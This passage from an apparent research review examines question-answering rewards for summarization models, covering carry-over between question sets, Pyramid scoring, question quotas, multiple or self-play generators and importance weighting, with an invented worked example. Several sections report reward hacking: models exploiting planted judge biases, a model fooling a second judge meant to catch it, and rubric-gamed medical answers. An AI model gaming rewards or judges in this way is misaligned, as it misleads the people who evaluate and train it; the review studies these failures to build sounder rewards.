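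Training also has to last long enough for models to start exploiting a bias. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that planted eight biases in judges. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for planting such biases, and the same approach would suit a question generator. For example, dates could be the subject of 10%, 40% and 70% of the questions in three training runs. If the summaries contained more dates each time, the generator's preferences would be the obvious cause.

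### A worked example

Suppose the test gives these invented scores, all at equal length:

| Summarizer | Entity questions | Why-and-how questions | Human-ranked facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Trained on entity questions | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Trained on why-and-how questions | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The share of a gain that carries over is the gain on another measure divided by the gain on the training questions:

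$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{\text{gain on the other measure}}{\text{gain on the training questions}}$$

Training on entity questions raised the score on those questions by 0.22. It raised the score on why-and-how questions by 0.01, so 5% of the gain carried over, and lowered the score on human-ranked facts by 0.01 (−5%). Training on why-and-how questions raised the score on those questions by 0.18, on entity questions by 0.05 (28% carry-over) and on human-ranked facts by 0.11 (61%).

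The entity-trained summarizer has learned to include the details its generator tends to write questions about, and has learned almost nothing else. If the researchers had tested it only on fresh entity questions, they would have reported a large success. It does not seem to have become worse at covering important facts, since 0.44 is about the same as 0.45. But the other summarizer reached 0.56 with the same number of words, so the choice of questions made a difference of 0.12. The extra names may have replaced vague phrases, or content that none of the three measures covers.

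The carry-over may be uneven because an explanation often mentions the people and amounts involved, while a list of names doesn't explain anything. Still, 39% of the gain from why-and-how training did not carry over to the human-ranked facts, so part of what this summarizer learned is probably specific to its generator too.

These ratios are imprecise. If each score comes from 500 independent questions or facts, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.03. Even if the gains on the training questions were known exactly, the carry-over to human-ranked facts could then range from −33% to 23% for entity training and from 27% to 95% for why-and-how training. These ranges don't overlap, but they don't account for variation between training runs or for the dependence between questions about the same article. Several runs per generator and a few hundred articles would make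 the comparison much more reliable, and scoring all the summarizers on the same questions would also help.

### The closest real data

Brach, Koštáľ and Galke Poech (2025), in *Chain of Summaries*, measured something similar without training a model. In their method, a language model writes questions about a document, finds the ones the summary doesn't answer, and revises the summary, usually over ten rounds with one question each. They then scored the summaries on human-written questions from TriviaQA and SQuAD. The table gives the gains in F1 over the unrevised summaries and the carry-over calculated from those gains.

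| Model | TriviaQA: own questions | TriviaQA: people's questions | Carry-over | SQuAD: own questions | SQuAD: people's questions | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.05 | 0.07 | 140% | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 56% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.29 | 0.12 | 41% | 0.23 | 0.02 | 9% |

The TriviaQA results are encouraging, while the SQuAD results look like those of the entity-trained summarizer in the example. But the unrevised SQuAD summaries already scored within 0.02 of the full articles, so they had almost no room to improve, and carry-over on SQuAD means little.

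A variant that gave the model 50 questions at once showed more clearly that a summary can get better at answering one set of questions and worse at another. Qwen's score on the questions it had used rose from 0.23 to over 0.5, while its score on people's questions fell from 0.48 to about 0.4. A small model may handle 50 requests at once badly, since giving Qwen ten questions in each of five rounds raised its score on people's questions to 0.53.

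None of this measures importance, because trivia questions are mostly about names and facts. The prompt for the generated questions also specified answers of a word or short phrase. In one example, a two-sentence summary about Sherlock Holmes becomes a string of separate statements, including his estimated year of birth and the director of some of the films. Brach and colleagues consider this denser summary better because they want summaries for language models to consult. It is also much longer, and they did not compare summaries at equal length.

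### Why a related generator is a weak check

A held-out generator from the same model family as the training generator was probably trained on similar data and may produce similar kinds of questions. If both often generate questions about dates, a summarizer that has learned to include dates will score well on questions from either.

No one seems to have directly measured how similar the preferences of related generators are, but related models do make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlated more strongly between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Using a generator from a different developer may therefore not be enough. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading judge models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the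 same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. Leading models and open-weight models shared fewer errors with each other than within their own groups, so an open-weight model may be a better check on a leading one. A simple rule for choosing answer spans would be an even more independent check.

A held-out grader can be fooled too. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model that was trained against one judge and then won 89.6% of creative writing comparisons under a separate judge meant to catch models that fool the first. But gains can also hold up when the new judge comes from a different model family. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the original family of judges measured a gain of 0.069 on 12 tasks, and a judge from another company measured a gain of 0.129 on the same tasks.

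Even an independent generator can only check whether answers are present. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical requests, rewarding it for meeting lists of criteria. When three leading judges from different companies used the lists, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests, but without the lists they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

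On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, but relevance fell by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in the lists rewarded an answer for containing something. A question-answering reward gives credit only for what a summary contains, although a length budget would prevent much of the bloat. The test therefore also needs people's judgments about what belongs in a summary.

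### Facts ranked by people

The best-known way to get such judgments is the *Pyramid* method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004. Several people each write a summary of the document. Annotators divide these summaries into *summary content units*, which are single pieces of information such as "the council will close the pool". Different wordings of the same information count as one unit. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. As *Generating Extractive Summaries of Scientific Paradigms* (2014) explains, a new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible with the same number of units.

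Suppose five people summarize the article about the swimming pool. All five mention the closure, four the danger from snow, two the cost and one the distance to the other pool. Nobody mentions the day or Ruth Adeyemi. The summary with the reason has a total weight of 5 + 4 = 9, the maximum for two units, and scores 1. The Adeyemi summary has 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 out of a possible 11 for three units and scores 0.73. The question-answering reward was higher for the Adeyemi summary, at 0.83 compared with 0.33 for the summary with the reason.

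A summary that mentions only the closure would also score 1, so a test of coverage should instead divide by the highest total possible within the length budget. *Automated text summarisation and evidence-based medicine* (2017) describes this version.

The method is expensive because it needs several human summaries per document and trained annotators. *Artemis* (2020) notes that the number of units keeps growing as more people write summaries, because they consider different facts important. People also divide texts into facts differently. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) had annotators and language models split German administrative documents into single facts, and their agreement remained highly variable even after several rounds of detailed guidelines.

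Cheaper versions lose some of the information. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) lets untrained workers do the annotation. According to *QAPyramid* (2024), this simplification also works with a single human summary, but every unit then has the same weight. *QAPyramid* itself replaces the units with question-answer pairs that follow fixed rules, which makes them more reproducible. *Artemis* has several judges select important sentences from the source, which gives each sentence a weight without any units. However, a long sentence can contain both a reason and a trivial date, and the single weight covers both.

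Direct ratings, like those in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, are another option, but they may not match what people include when space is short. For the test, it seems best to have people from the intended audience write summaries within the summarizer's length budget. Using two separate groups of writers would show how much the result depends on who writes the summaries.

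### Quotas by section and question type

If the test shows that a summarizer has picked up its generator's preferences, the simplest remedy is to set the mix of questions in advance. In the factory example, questions about the reason and the help for workers are 20% of the total. Suppose a quota raises them to 50% without changing the proportions within each group. A 16-word summary that gives the four short facts then has an expected score of 0.50, while one that gives the company, the jobs and the reason has an expected score of 0.58.

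So the quota gets the reason into the summary. But a summary with the company, the date and the reason also scores 0.58, even though its coverage is only 0.53 instead of 0.68, because a quota by type does not distinguish important figures from unimportant ones.

*Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SummQ, a system in which language-model agents cooperate to refine a summary, without training on a reward. Some agents summarize a long document, while others write a quiz to a quota of ten multiple-choice, ten true-or-false and ten short-answer questions. An examinee agent takes the quiz using only the summary, and its mistakes guide the next revision. The cycle runs up to three times.

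Agents that review the quiz check that its questions cover every major section and are spread over the beginning, middle and end. The target mix is 30% easy, 50% medium and 20% hard questions, where a hard question requires reasoning over several sentences. At least 40% of the questions should test memory or understanding, and fewer than 20% should require evaluation or invention.

On film scripts, removing the quiz lowered ROUGE-1 from 39.3 to 34.3 when each role had one agent and from 41.6 to 39.5 when it had three. The quiz clearly helps, but we can't tell whether the quotas do, because no version kept the quiz and dropped the quotas. Early quizzes drew mostly on the start and end of a script, while the third round's questions were more evenly spread, which suggests the reviewers' demands had some effect on where the questions came from.

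In a human evaluation, five doctoral students compared summaries of 20 research papers and preferred SummQ's to GPT-4o's in 88% of comparisons and to o3's in 82%. But SummQ's summaries averaged 2,084 words, compared with 982 for GPT-4o's and 1,450 for o3's. After GPT-4o shortened SummQ's summaries to 1,573 words, its preference rates fell to 65% and 60%, and its summaries were still the longest. How SummQ would do under a tight length limit is therefore unknown.

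SummQ costs $1.95 per script with one agent per role and $14.45 with three, compared with $0.18 for a single prompt. A reward with quotas would not need all these agents, only a way to classify questions and replace the surplus. Bad questions may be a bigger problem than the expense. In a news article, a fixed share of questions about the last paragraphs would reward summaries for including marginal details. Some documents also give no reasons for anything, and a generator that must produce "why" questions about them may invent reasons.

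### Several generators at once

A reward can also combine questions from different generators. If each supplies an equal share, a fact's weight is the average of its weights under all of them. This helps only to the extent that the generators differ in how often they ask about each fact. In the factory example, a 16-word summary includes the reason only if more than 28% of the questions are about it. Adding a second generator with half its questions about the reason would raise that share from 12% to 31%. If 30% of the second generator's questions were about the reason, the share would rise to 21%, and the summary would still omit the reason.

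The evidence for using a mixture of models is inconclusive. In the captioning experiment of Tang and colleagues, questions from four models worked better than questions from one, mostly on charts and infographics. SummQ's ROUGE-1 rose from 41.6 with three GPT-4o agents per role to between 48.1 and 49.4 when some were newer models. But it was 49.2 with GPT-4.1 alone, so much of the increase may come from using stronger models. The mixtures did score higher on ROUGE-L, at 21.4 to 22.9 against 19.0. But they changed which models wrote the summaries as well as the quizzes, so it is unclear how much varied questions contributed.

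*Judging the Judges* suggests that how judges are combined matters. Training on the average of two judges gave a model that scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training on each alone. Leaving out the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. Leaving out disagreements is riskier with question generators, because those disagreements may reveal a missing reason.

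Rewarding a summary by its lowest score from any generator would instead make use of the disagreement between generators. Suppose 40% of a second generator's questions are about the reason, 28% about the help, 15% about the jobs, 10% about the company, 5% about the date and 2% about the manager. The four short facts score 0.80 with the original generator and 0.32 with this one, while the readers' choice scores 0.57 and 0.65. The readers' choice leads by only 0.05 on average (0.61 to 0.56), but by 0.25 on lowest score (0.57 to 0.32). Nobody seems to have tried this with summaries. One generator with poor questions could also dominate the reward, and every generator adds computation to each training step.

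### Weighting questions by importance

Another option is to keep the generator's questions and give some of them more weight in the reward. Each fact's influence is then $g(f)\,w(f)$, where $w(f)$ is the weight of a question about it. To match the readers' weights $v(f)$ exactly, $w(f)$ would have to be proportional to $v(f)/g(f)$, which is about 2.8 for the reason in the factory example and 0.13 for the manager.

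A model asked to rate importance estimates $v$ rather than this ratio, so frequent questions still count for too much. Even with perfect ratings as weights, the reason would have slightly less influence than the number of jobs, although readers value the reason much more. The summary would still improve, because the company, the jobs and the reason would now count for more than the four short facts. But weighting has no effect on a fact that never comes up in a question. Choosing and ranking the facts first, then writing one question for each, would avoid both problems.

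There is little direct evidence that weighting questions by importance helps. QuestEval's learned weights improved agreement with human ratings only slightly, and learning them required a large collection of human summaries. A language model can supply the weights without human summaries, but the reward then reflects what that model rates as important instead of what the generator tends to ask about. Large weights on rare questions also make the reward noisier.

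### A generator that keeps learning

A frozen generator produces questions about the help for factory workers 8% of the time, even after every summary has stopped mentioning it. A generator rewarded when the reader fails would shift its questions toward that gap. It could also find omissions that nobody thought to put in a quota, such as a qualification that reverses the meaning of a result. *Descriptive History Representations* (2025) proposes such a generator for exposing what a condensed history omits, but leaves it to future work. RubiCap applies a similar idea by changing its criteria for captions.

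However, rewarding the generator only for failures ignores importance. Suppose the generator can produce questions about any of the six factory facts and both models act optimally. The summary has room for only 16 of the 32 words of facts, so the summarizer can do no better than include each fact half the time, for example by alternating between the four short facts and the two long ones. The average coverage is 0.50, which beats the 0.42 from the frozen generator but falls well short of the 0.68 readers could have, because the summarizer is penalized as much for omitting the manager's age as for omitting the reason. In practice, such a generator may drift toward trivia, since a good short summary always leaves out many minor details.

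In experiments on reasoning, models improved more when the question generator was updated than when it was frozen. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains one model both to write questions from documents and to answer them without the documents. The questions became harder over training, and the success rate of a fixed earlier version of the model fell from 55% to 35%. The 4-billion-parameter model's average over eleven benchmarks rose from 35.8 to 44.9, compared with 43.0 when a much larger frozen model wrote the questions. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points with updating and 2.6 without.

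The change in the questions would be less useful in a summarization reward. Given a passage about the solar system, an early version of the generator produced a question about the Moon's diameter. A later version produced one about an invented alien planet with a perfect eclipse, where the task was to find the distance to the planet's star. The later question is good practice in reasoning, but it hardly tests whether a summary kept the passage's main points.

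*SPICE* rewards its question generator most when half the attempts at a question succeed. This worked better than rewarding failure, with an average of 44.9 against 40.7. With summaries, this reward favors questions about facts that some summaries contain and others lack. Those questions are useful for GRPO, but the generator gets little reward for asking about a fact that every summary in the group omits. All attempts at such a question fail, and the *SPICE* formula then gives the generator only 0.04 out of 1.

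Unanswerable questions are the other danger, since a reader always fails them. The usual check of each question against the source is a safeguard, and *Search Self-play* (2025) uses a similar filter. But *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) points out that a question writer with enough freedom can hit its target success rate whatever the solver does. For example, if a question has two equally good answers and only one is marked correct, a reader might get it right half the time with any summary.

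Several methods limit the drift. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) keeps the question writer close to its starting model, which prevents meaningless questions but also preserves more of its original preferences. *D²Evo* (2026) gives the question writer real problems of medium difficulty as examples. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) ties each question about a video to an event from a verified list, and brings back old questions so that the solver keeps practicing them. Questions about summaries could similarly be tied to a list of facts that people had ranked by importance, so that the generator would look for omissions only among facts that matter.

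Updating the question generator also makes progress harder to measure. A fall in the reward may mean that the summaries got worse or that the questions got harder. Scores can also rise without the summaries improving. SummQ does no training, but its quiz writers see which questions the summary failed to answer before they revise the quiz, so part of the rise in quiz scores from round to round may come from questions shifting toward what the summary already contains. A summarizer trained with a changing generator therefore needs a frozen set of test questions, as well as the human-ranked facts.
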